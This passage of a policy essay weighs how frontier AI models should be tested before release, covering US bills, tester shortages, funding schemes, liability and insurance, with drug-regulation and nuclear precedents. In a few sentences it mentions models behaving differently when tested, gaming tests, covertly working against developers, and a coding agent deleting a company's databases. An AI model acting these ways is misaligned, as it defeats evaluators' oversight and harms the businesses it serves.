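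The comparison with aircraft supports letting someone other than the manufacturer make the final decision, but it gives less reason to trust the tests. Aviation inspectors understand more about how wings fail than AI testers understand about how models fail, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being tested. If an agency blocked releases based on today's AI tests, errors in those tests could lead to wrong decisions that developers would have to follow.

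The FRONTIER Act requires no government test before release. Developers above its computing threshold would publish information about their models and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and the few largest would retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

Its strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days, and then for 90, after finding in writing that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of property damage, so one hospital break-in would probably not qualify. The power also covers development and internal use, which a check on public release would miss. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the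 Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it exempts incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

None of these plans was law at the start of December 2026. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would stay in force. She had published an outline on 19 November but no new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the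 law firm Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill closest to a true government test, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November, and it went to two House committees. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. As in OpenAI's plan, it could release the model if the NSA did not finish in time.

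### Too few testers

Suppose five developers each finish six models a year, and the government has enough staff to test 24 of the 30. The deadline determines what happens to the other six.

If developers may release a model once the deadline has passed, six models go out untested each year. Assuming those six are a random selection, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models it is used on would let the government catch only 64% of all dangerous models.

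A deadline would probably cut short the tests of the most worrying models, because those take longest to examine. In the earlier example, nine models in ten are harmless and need 20 days of testing, while the tenth is dangerous and needs 120. Testers with a 30-day deadline would have time to finish testing the harmless models but not the dangerous one. Gottheimer's 60-day deadline would expire when they were halfway through testing it.

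Without a deadline, every model would get its test, but the queue would grow by six models each year. A model submitted after one year would wait three months before testers started on it, and one submitted after two years would wait six months. Developers would have no way to plan their releases, and harmless models would wait as long as dangerous ones.

In the EU, developers may release models without waiting for the Commission. If the Commission were understaffed, it would test fewer models, and outsiders might not notice because there would be no queue or missed deadline.

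Khan suggests giving an agency that misses its deadline a limited extension instead of making release automatic. Gottheimer's bill allows one such extension. A legislature could also start the testing period only when testers have working access to the model, since a developer would otherwise gain by handing it over slowly. It could permit a limited release during the extension, so that society loses less from a late test.

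More testers would help most, but experienced people are scarce. Khan thinks their pay is a tighter limit than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test their models itself instead of building up and certifying a private industry of assessors.

In June the government relied on the companies to help with testing. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington during the tests of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised staff and chips for future tests. Getting help this way is quick, and the companies' engineers know their models best. But testers who depend on a developer to explain its model may struggle to notice what the developer has overlooked or prefers not to mention.

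### Political misuse and foreign rivals

Officials who can stop a release can use that power to punish a company they dislike. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that this is more likely in a system without published criteria or a right of appeal. The events of June give the worry some support, since Anthropic received a binding order while OpenAI received a request. Anthropic said at the time that it had no detailed written explanation, and its later tests suggested that models already on sale could do the same things. But OpenAI faced restrictions within two weeks, so haste and alarm about cyberattacks explain these events at least as well as favouritism does.

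OpenAI would give the testers no power to block a release. That would prevent misuse of the new law, but the government delayed GPT-5.6 without any such power. The FRONTIER Act would do more to limit officials. A company subject to a blocking order could get a quick hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A formal power to block, with these limits, could leave companies less exposed than they were in June.

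One weakness of Executive Order 14409 is that a company can't easily dispute a threshold when the tests behind it are secret. But secrecy keeps attackers from learning what the testers look for and stops developers from training models to pass, so an independent reviewer with a security clearance may be a better remedy than publishing the tests. Another weakness is that the government helps choose trusted partners, which gives it influence over which businesses get the best defensive tools first.

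Some critics think the large developers would misuse the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would revive accusations that it wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. The plan's thresholds exempt small firms entirely, but a new company would face all the requirements at once when it grew large enough to compete with Anthropic. Khan makes the same objection to OpenAI's plan.

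The other main objection is that American tests would help China. By Amodei's estimate, a 30-day test would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the American lead. But internal research can continue during the test, so the developer is more likely to lose customers than its technical lead. A law can limit that loss by covering every model sold in the country, wherever it was built. The EU's rules already apply to American and Chinese companies that sell there.

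Suspending a model that people already use may do more damage abroad than briefly delaying its release. Greenberg Traurig advised companies with international operations to prepare for export controls on other frontier models. A European business that took this advice seriously might well want a supplier outside the United States.

A release law cannot keep out a model whose weights anyone can download. Gottheimer has proposed banning such Chinese models from government devices, which would protect official data but leave criminals free to use them. Testing an American model still makes sense when it can do something dangerous that no available model can. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, then Fable 5 does not meet that condition, at least for the technique in Amazon's report.

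## Who pays for the checks

More thorough testing costs money, whether a company or a government does it. That money is hard to raise because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

Suppose a reliable test for hacking skill would cost $20 million to develop. It would save each of five developers $6 million and spare outsiders $50 million of expected harm, for a total benefit of $80 million. No developer will spend $20 million to save $6 million. The five could split the cost at $4 million each, but anyone can use a published method, so each would rather let the other four pay, which economists call free-riding.

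Rivals gain little when a developer runs an existing test on its own model, so free-riding matters less in this case. But the developer pays for the staff and chips and bears the delay, while most of the harm that testing prevents would have fallen on others. The costs also recur, because a test loses value as newer models learn to recognise it.

| Source of money | Who chooses the tester | What it rewards | Where it breaks |
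|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own budget | The developer | Finding faults that customers would notice | Testing competes with products for staff and chips |
| Direct payment to outsiders | The developer | Keeping the client | Testers soften bad news |
| Fees paid into a common pool | A regulator, or a random draw | Accuracy or speed, depending on the terms | Qualified testers are few, and the payers bargain over the terms |
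| Public budgets | The government | Whatever politicians value | Budgets are small and officials can interfere |
| Industry or charitable funds | The fund's managers | Research that wins grants | Donors can stop giving |
| Advance commitments to buy | Nobody; any team can try | Meeting the specification | The specification may miss the real danger |

### The developer's own budget

A developer's own staff know the model best and can start testing it during training. Their testing also costs little compared with the company's revenue. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards, which cost $2.1 million at an assumed $3 an hour. If Anthropic moved 150 people to safety work for its six-week training delay, at $1 million a year each, their time cost about $17 million, or 0.1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

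Delaying a release costs a developer far more than testers do. The earlier estimate for Anthropic was about $390 million a month. A developer can therefore afford many more testers if they shorten the delay even slightly, but it has much less reason to pay for tests that would lengthen the delay.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a developer spends on safety. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants companies to publish how they divide their computing power among research, training and customers, and notes that the law requires almost none of this disclosure. Promises about internal budgets have also proved unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received the promised share.

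### When the tested company pays the tester

An outside tester has a reason to be gentle with the developer that hires it, because the developer pays the bill and decides whom to hire for the next model. There are only about five frontier developers, so a tester with a reputation for harsh reports could quickly run out of clients. To keep its clients, a tester can choose easier tasks or describe a worrying result mildly, neither of which requires it to lie.

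METR has avoided part of this problem by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Plants that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves.

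The rules looked strict, since auditors needed a certificate, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than a proper audit would have cost most of them, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. A random draw placed 233 of them in a new system, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the research. It changed four things:

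- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings (back-checks);
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just within it, in 29% of audits. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work.

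In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut theirs the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

The result suggests a risk in the FRONTIER Act, which would have larger AI companies pay for their own yearly audits. The bill would also require licences for the organisations that assess the largest developers, but licensing may not prevent misreporting, since Gujarat's auditors were certified when they misreported almost three in ten readings.

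### Five companies instead of 473 plants

The payment method would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public office could assign the testers and pay them a fixed rate. A tester would then have less to lose from a harsh report.

Random assignment is harder because AI testers specialise. Apollo looks for models that work covertly against their developers, while METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A random draw could pick the wrong tester for the job. In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Fatima Faisal Khan names rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies for auditors who depend on their clients, but she adds that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI. A random draw would need at least two or three teams in each speciality.

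Back-checks work less well with so few models. With 30 models a year and 5% of them dangerous, as in the earlier examples, repeating 20% of the tests means six back-checks a year. These would include a dangerous model only about once every three years, which is too rare to judge a tester's accuracy.

With only 30 models, though, the fund could afford to have a second team repeat every test. It could also plant a known fault in a model and see whether the testers found it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that recommends a contract in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

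Pollution is also easier to measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If two AI teams use the same flawed method, paying them for matching results rewards them for making the same mistake.

Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant, close it, or cut off its water and electricity. An AI developer that lets testers in voluntarily can stop letting them in. A common pool would therefore need a law or a binding contract that guarantees access. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs greatly from the industries they studied. Their experiment is still strong evidence against letting the tested company choose and pay its own examiner when there is a practical alternative.

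### What delay cost in drug approval

Fees can also pay for a regulator's own staff, as they have for new drugs in the United States since 1992. Economists have studied both the delays that led to these fees and the effects of shortening those delays.

Since 1938, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. At first, an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time, much as OpenAI would let developers release a model when government testers miss their deadline. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

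The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half. He calculated that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. The net loss equaled a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on prescription drugs.

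Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains a good part of the American decline, but not all of it.

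A second objection is that Peltzman inferred a drug's value from what doctors and patients bought, which assumes they eventually learned which drugs worked. The law existed because many people doubted that. His method also provides little information about rare disasters. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older safety rule, so that success doesn't show whether the extra proof required by the new law was worthwhile.

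Peltzman pointed out that approving a harmful drug is a more visible mistake than delaying a good one. Victims of a harmful drug and their families know whom to blame, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. An AI agency with the power to block releases would have the same reason to be too slow, and a staff shortage would make it slower still.

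### Fees that bought faster reviews

By the early 1990s, the FDA often took more than two years to review an ordinary new drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay a fee for each application and yearly fees for their products and factories. The FDA planned to hire about 600 people with the money. In return, it promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90% of the most important ones within six.

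A company paid for a review whether or not the FDA approved its drug, and it couldn't choose the reviewer, which limited the conflict of interest. The FDA could collect the fees only if Congress kept its own contribution above a set level, so legislators couldn't simply replace public money with industry money.

Reviews became much faster. The typical approval time for ordinary drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (2002), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was similar before and after the law, at 3.1% and 3.5%.

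Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies combined, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that were approved under the faster system and later proved unsafe. Even if the fee law caused all of it, the loss was about 56,000 years of life.

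*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Companies were several times more likely to withdraw the deadline drugs later for safety reasons, a difference that the averages above don't show. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the size of the effect is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Both findings can be correct, since a law can save lives overall while its deadlines lead reviewers to approve some drugs too early.

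The fees also gave the industry influence over what the FDA does. Congress renews the law every five years, after the agency has negotiated its targets with the companies. The companies were paying for faster reviews, which they mostly got, and for the first ten years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval.

A similar fee for AI models would be small. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. If developers submitted 30 models a year, a fee of $2.8 million per model would cover that. The fee for a full drug application has been more than $4 million in recent years. Anthropic earned $2.8 million about every 22 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so if the fee shortened its wait by even a day, it would probably pay for itself. The drug law waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI law could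 do the same for newcomers.

The comparison is limited because AI testers don't yet have a method as reliable as the randomised trial, the established method for testing drugs. Drug companies run these trials themselves, and their fees pay reviewers to examine the results. In AI, fees would pay for more people and shorten the queue, but a faster review with a poor test would still miss dangerous models.

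### Public budgets

A government tester doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract, and it can share its methods with everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release and does its own research. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment.

ABC News (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Other sources give different figures, perhaps because they count different things. IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), who work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, give a figure of $11 million in *NIST Budget Update*. They also set out the administration's request to raise it to $28 million in 2027.

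A bill in the House of Representatives would provide more money, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Jay Obernolte hopes to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. At a hearing in January 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

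The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic took to earn each sum in the third quarter of 2026, with pounds converted at about $1.30.

| Yearly budget | Amount | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now | $10 million | 1.3 hours |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | $28 million | 3.7 hours |
| CAISI, IFP's proposal | $84 million | 11 hours |
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | 11 hours |
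| CAISI, House bill | $100 million | 13 hours |

Most of any budget increase would pay for staff. IFP's $84 million comes from an earlier plan for 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person, including equipment and other costs. That is generous for a government office, but the office has to compete with what AI companies pay. Khan says secure computers for classified work would also be a large expense. She warns that the agency will have to hire from AI companies and so needs rules to stop staff from judging their former or future employers.

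Public money brings its own political risks. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a report published by ABC News) that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

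Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, but more money would not reassure anyone if the centre's findings stayed secret.

Under the budget request, CAISI would have two jobs that may conflict. According to Gates and Szakal, the centre would use the extra money to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and also to speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. A centre that must promote American models has some reason not to publish bad news about them. A multi-year budget set by Congress, with a duty to publish test results, would protect the testers better than a larger sum that officials could withdraw at any time.

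### Industry and charitable funds

Companies can reduce free-riding by paying into a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable donors. The fund pays independent researchers to develop tests and study dangerous abilities in AI models. At launch, it held about as much as CAISI receives in a year.

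A public body can also manage private donations. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs, funds research on keeping AI systems under control. OpenAI promised the project £5.6 million, which helped bring the total to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the money but doesn't choose the researchers, just as plants didn't choose their auditors under Gujarat's central pool.

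Such funds suit the invention of new methods, which benefits everyone but which no single developer wants to pay for. They are less suitable for routine tests before each release, because researchers apply for grants to do something new and few would build a career on running the same test on model after model. Voluntary funds also remain small because each company can rely on the others to contribute, and a company that dislikes the findings can withdraw without breaking any rule.

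### Paying only for a test that works

In an advance commitment, a buyer promises to pay for something that doesn't exist yet if it meets a published specification. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had to develop and produce the vaccines before they received the money.

Governments or AI developers could promise $50 million for a test that catches at least 80% of models with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and wrongly flags no more than 10% of harmless ones. The buyer would keep the models used to judge the tests secret so that teams couldn't tailor their tests to them. It wouldn't have to guess which team was most promising, and it would pay nothing if every team failed.

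IFP proposes a similar arrangement, in which charities would fund prizes and CAISI would run the competitions. The prizes would reward ways to verify that companies or countries are keeping an agreement, rather than tests for dangerous abilities. A prize is usually a single payment, while a purchase commitment can also pay for using the winning method on later models, which gives the winner a reason to keep the method up to date.

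The difficulty is specifying what the test must do. A test might find every fault the buyer planted and still miss one that arose naturally in training. The vaccine commitment avoided much of this problem because suitable vaccines were already nearly finished, and doctors knew how to measure whether they worked. For AI, the buyer may have to fund research into what makes a good test before it can specify one.

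Small teams also need money before they succeed. If developing a test costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of meeting the specification, the payment for success must exceed $40 million for the attempt to be worthwhile. Even then, a non-profit may not be able to raise the first $10 million. The buyer could offer part of it as a grant, but would then have to choose which teams to fund.

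## Liability, insurance and safe harbours

Liability lets the developer decide how much testing to buy. If a company must pay for the harm its model does, each test that makes harm less likely also lowers its expected damages. The company should keep buying tests until another dollar of testing saves less than a dollar of expected damages. Fees, public budgets and advance commitments can also fund testing, but only after somebody has decided how much to buy. A tax on risky releases requires an official who can estimate the harm in advance.

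Suppose the first $10 million of testing lowers a developer's expected damages by $60 million, the next $10 million by $25 million and a third $10 million by $6 million. The developer would spend $20 million, which is also the right amount for society if the damages equal the full harm. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this result assumes rational, well-informed companies and courts that work properly. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, though most of the article discusses how far real markets fall short of the ideal.

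Victims who sue usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took less care than it reasonably should have. A court must then decide which tests a careful developer would have run. Under strict liability, victims need only show that the model caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a template bill that would apply strict liability to frontier developers and void contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses, since developers have less reason to test if they can pass those losses on. A Senate discussion draft from March would let people sue under either rule, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

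Even under strict liability, victims must trace the harm to the developer's model. A hospital that cannot show which model its attackers used collects nothing from the developer. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the developer will factor only half the harm into its decisions.

### When a developer cannot pay

Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the equivalent of 50,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. A $200 million test would halve that chance, reducing expected harm from $500 million to $250 million. The test would therefore save society $50 million more than it costs.

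The developer, however, can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. The test lowers its expected damages only from $100 million to $50 million. It would spend $200 million to save $50 million, so it does not test. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay more than it has.

A legislature could require the developer to have a set sum available for victims, counting its own assets and its insurance together. If the insurance premium equals the expected claims, the developer's choice looks like this:

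| Money available to victims | What the $200 million test saves the developer | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| $300 billion | $150 million | No |
| $400 billion | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |

At $300 billion, victims of a disaster would receive three times as much as before, but the developer still wouldn't buy this test unless its price fell below $150 million.

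Anthropic resembles the company in the example. Mowshowitz notes that it has raised $141 billion and spent little of it. But it has committed to spend far more than its cash on chips and servers, so suppliers might compete with victims for the money. Shareholders have a further reason for care because they could also lose the value of the business itself. However, that value might collapse after a catastrophe whatever the courts decided, and then it could not be used to pay victims.

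The example assumes that the test does not delay the model's release. Earlier estimates put the cost of a month's delay at about $390 million in revenue for Anthropic, and $5 billion for the US economy if no rival had a comparable model. A developer facing full liability might therefore wait a month to avoid $1 billion in expected damages, although the country would lose five times what it gained. Making a company pay for all the harm from a model can cause too much delay if the company earns only a small part of the benefit.

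### What an insurer adds

Insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to test, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the premium is the same either way, testing saves the developer nothing on the insured part of any loss. Compulsory insurance therefore helps only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones.

In the example, a developer with $100 billion of its own would need $400 billion of insurance to cover the full amount. The premium would be $400 million, excluding the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that could confirm that the test was done and that it worked would lower the premium to $200 million. The other $50 million of savings would come from the lower risk to the developer's own money.

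Trout describes other ways to limit moral hazard. An insurer can make the developer bear the first part of any loss, inspect its work, or refuse cover unless it follows certain safety practices. It can also reject a claim if the developer broke the terms of the policy, for example through gross negligence. The threat of rejection may deter carelessness, but victims could go unpaid unless the law made the insurer pay them first and recover the money from the developer.

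An insurer might pay to invent tests. In the earlier free-riding example, the test would cost $20 million and save an insurer that covered all five developers $30 million in claims, so the insurer could fund it alone.

Insurers don't always behave this well. Critics whom Trout cites have found them undercharging to win customers, encouraging box-ticking and helping clients hide information. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer that would cover the few large developers against catastrophes only. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, since the risk would stay inside the company.

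Developers who formed a mutual insurer would pay for one another's accidents, so each would want the others to test their models. They would also own the body that inspected them and might agree to keep inspections lenient. A new developer would have to buy cover from an insurer that its competitors controlled. A law that created such a mutual would need to require independent inspectors and give newcomers the right to join on equal terms.

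### Little data, linked claims and limited capital

A car insurer can predict roughly how many customers will crash next year because it has records of millions of drivers. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. If developers release 30 frontier models a year and each model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 74% chance of a decade without one. At 0.2% the chance is still 55%. After ten years without a disaster, an insurer could hardly tell which figure was right, though the higher one implies twice the premium. The models would also have changed completely in that time.

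The claims may also arrive together. An insurer might cover 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about 100 claims in a typical year and almost never more than 140. If all the firms use the same AI model, one fault could cause losses at all of them at once. The insurer would then pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about 70 times as much money in reserve.

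Because of this worry, some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

Insurers offer far less cover than the $400 billion policy in the example. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, sells cover for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, or 1/8,000 of that amount, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody could sell it to them.

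Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

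If Congress required $500 billion of insurance now, no developer could comply, and the requirement would amount to a ban on releases. Developers could meet a lower requirement, but they would not pay for tests like the one in the example. Some industry officials want the government to cover losses above a certain level. Unless the government charged developers for this coverage according to their risk, taxpayers would bear the part of the loss that was meant to encourage testing.

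### Exclusions and new policies

Ordinary business insurance often covers AI risks by accident, because the policy neither includes nor excludes them. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered in this "silent" way. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In November 2025 the press reported that major insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from policies covering executives and professional errors. Some of the proposed wording would exclude any claim that resulted from using AI in any form.

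In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American policies are based on, added optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability cover, while narrower forms remove only some of these, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to, so the number of customers who have lost cover may be much smaller.

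Leading cyber insurers now state that their policies cover security failures caused by AI, although Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies are also usually written for break-ins, so they may pay nothing when an AI system does damage using access it already had. This kind of damage occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's databases in nine seconds.

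These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, and developers face larger and less familiar claims. The policies could still pay for some testing, because insurers often run simulations to estimate a model's error rate before they set a price, which amounts to an audit. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so a customer that switches to a new model has to go back to the insurer. Other policies exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, so they would be of little use for a frontier model.

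The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested another way insurance could put pressure on companies. Under the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, staff can report safety problems internally. Sacks said an insurer could sometimes use such a report to refuse to cover executives who are sued personally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage anyone from recording it.

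### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and made insurance compulsory. Today the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any losses above that.

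*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a frontier AI scheme based on this one. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, and victims could not sue the other companies involved. Insurance would be compulsory. The scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

Victims would know whom to claim from, and there would be some money to pay them. But a cap that makes the risk insurable also weakens the incentive to test. With liability capped at $16 billion, the $200 million test in the example would save the developer only $8 million. Reactor operators take expensive precautions anyway because a federal regulator licenses and inspects them. American AI developers have no such regulator, and Trout accepts that insurance would not replace one.

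The nuclear industry's shared payments are a more promising model. If five AI developers each promised to pay $100 billion after an accident at any of them, victims could receive the full $500 billion. A developer that ran the test would save itself $50 million on average and its four rivals $200 million in total. It still wouldn't test voluntarily, but its rivals would have good reason to insist, and a mutual insurer could make the test a condition of membership. However, the nuclear industry has more than 90 reactors to share the cost, while there are only about five frontier developers, few of which are likely to have $100 billion to spare.

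### Liccardo's safe harbour

Most liability schemes make careless developers pay damages, while a safe harbour protects careful developers from them. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, proposed a safe harbour in May 2026. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026), he argues that a regulator cannot write reliable safety rules for models that nobody can fully explain, but that a referee could still compare the models and judge which developers take the most care.

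CAISI, the government's testing centre, would identify the industry's best practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity, human safety or privacy, and the frontier models that met them. A developer whose model met the standard in one category would be protected from liability under state law for that category only, so good cybersecurity would not protect it from a privacy claim. Businesses that use AI would still answer to their usual regulators, so a bank could not excuse a bad loan decision by saying that its model had met the standard.

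The standard would rise as developers improved. Suppose the most careful developer tests its models for two weeks and CAISI adopts that as best practice for cybersecurity. If a rival then develops a four-week test that catches more dangerous models, CAISI can require the better test. Liccardo expects a "race to the top", because a developer that improves its safety can expose competitors to lawsuits in 50 states until they catch up.

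In the earlier example, a developer that could pay the full $500 billion would save $250 million in expected damages by running the $200 million test, or $500 million if the test also earned it complete protection from liability. A developer that could pay only $100 billion would save at most $100 million, even with complete protection, which is less than the test costs. To make up the difference, the protection would have to be worth another $100 million to that developer in other ways, such as attracting customers or simplifying compliance with state law.

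Liccardo's safe harbour would also lose value if Congress gave similar protection to every developer. A June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models, whether or not a developer met a safety standard (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would leave general consumer protection law in place, so the safe harbour would still offer some additional protection. In September, Liccardo was urging Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation.

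### Meeting the standard and stopping there

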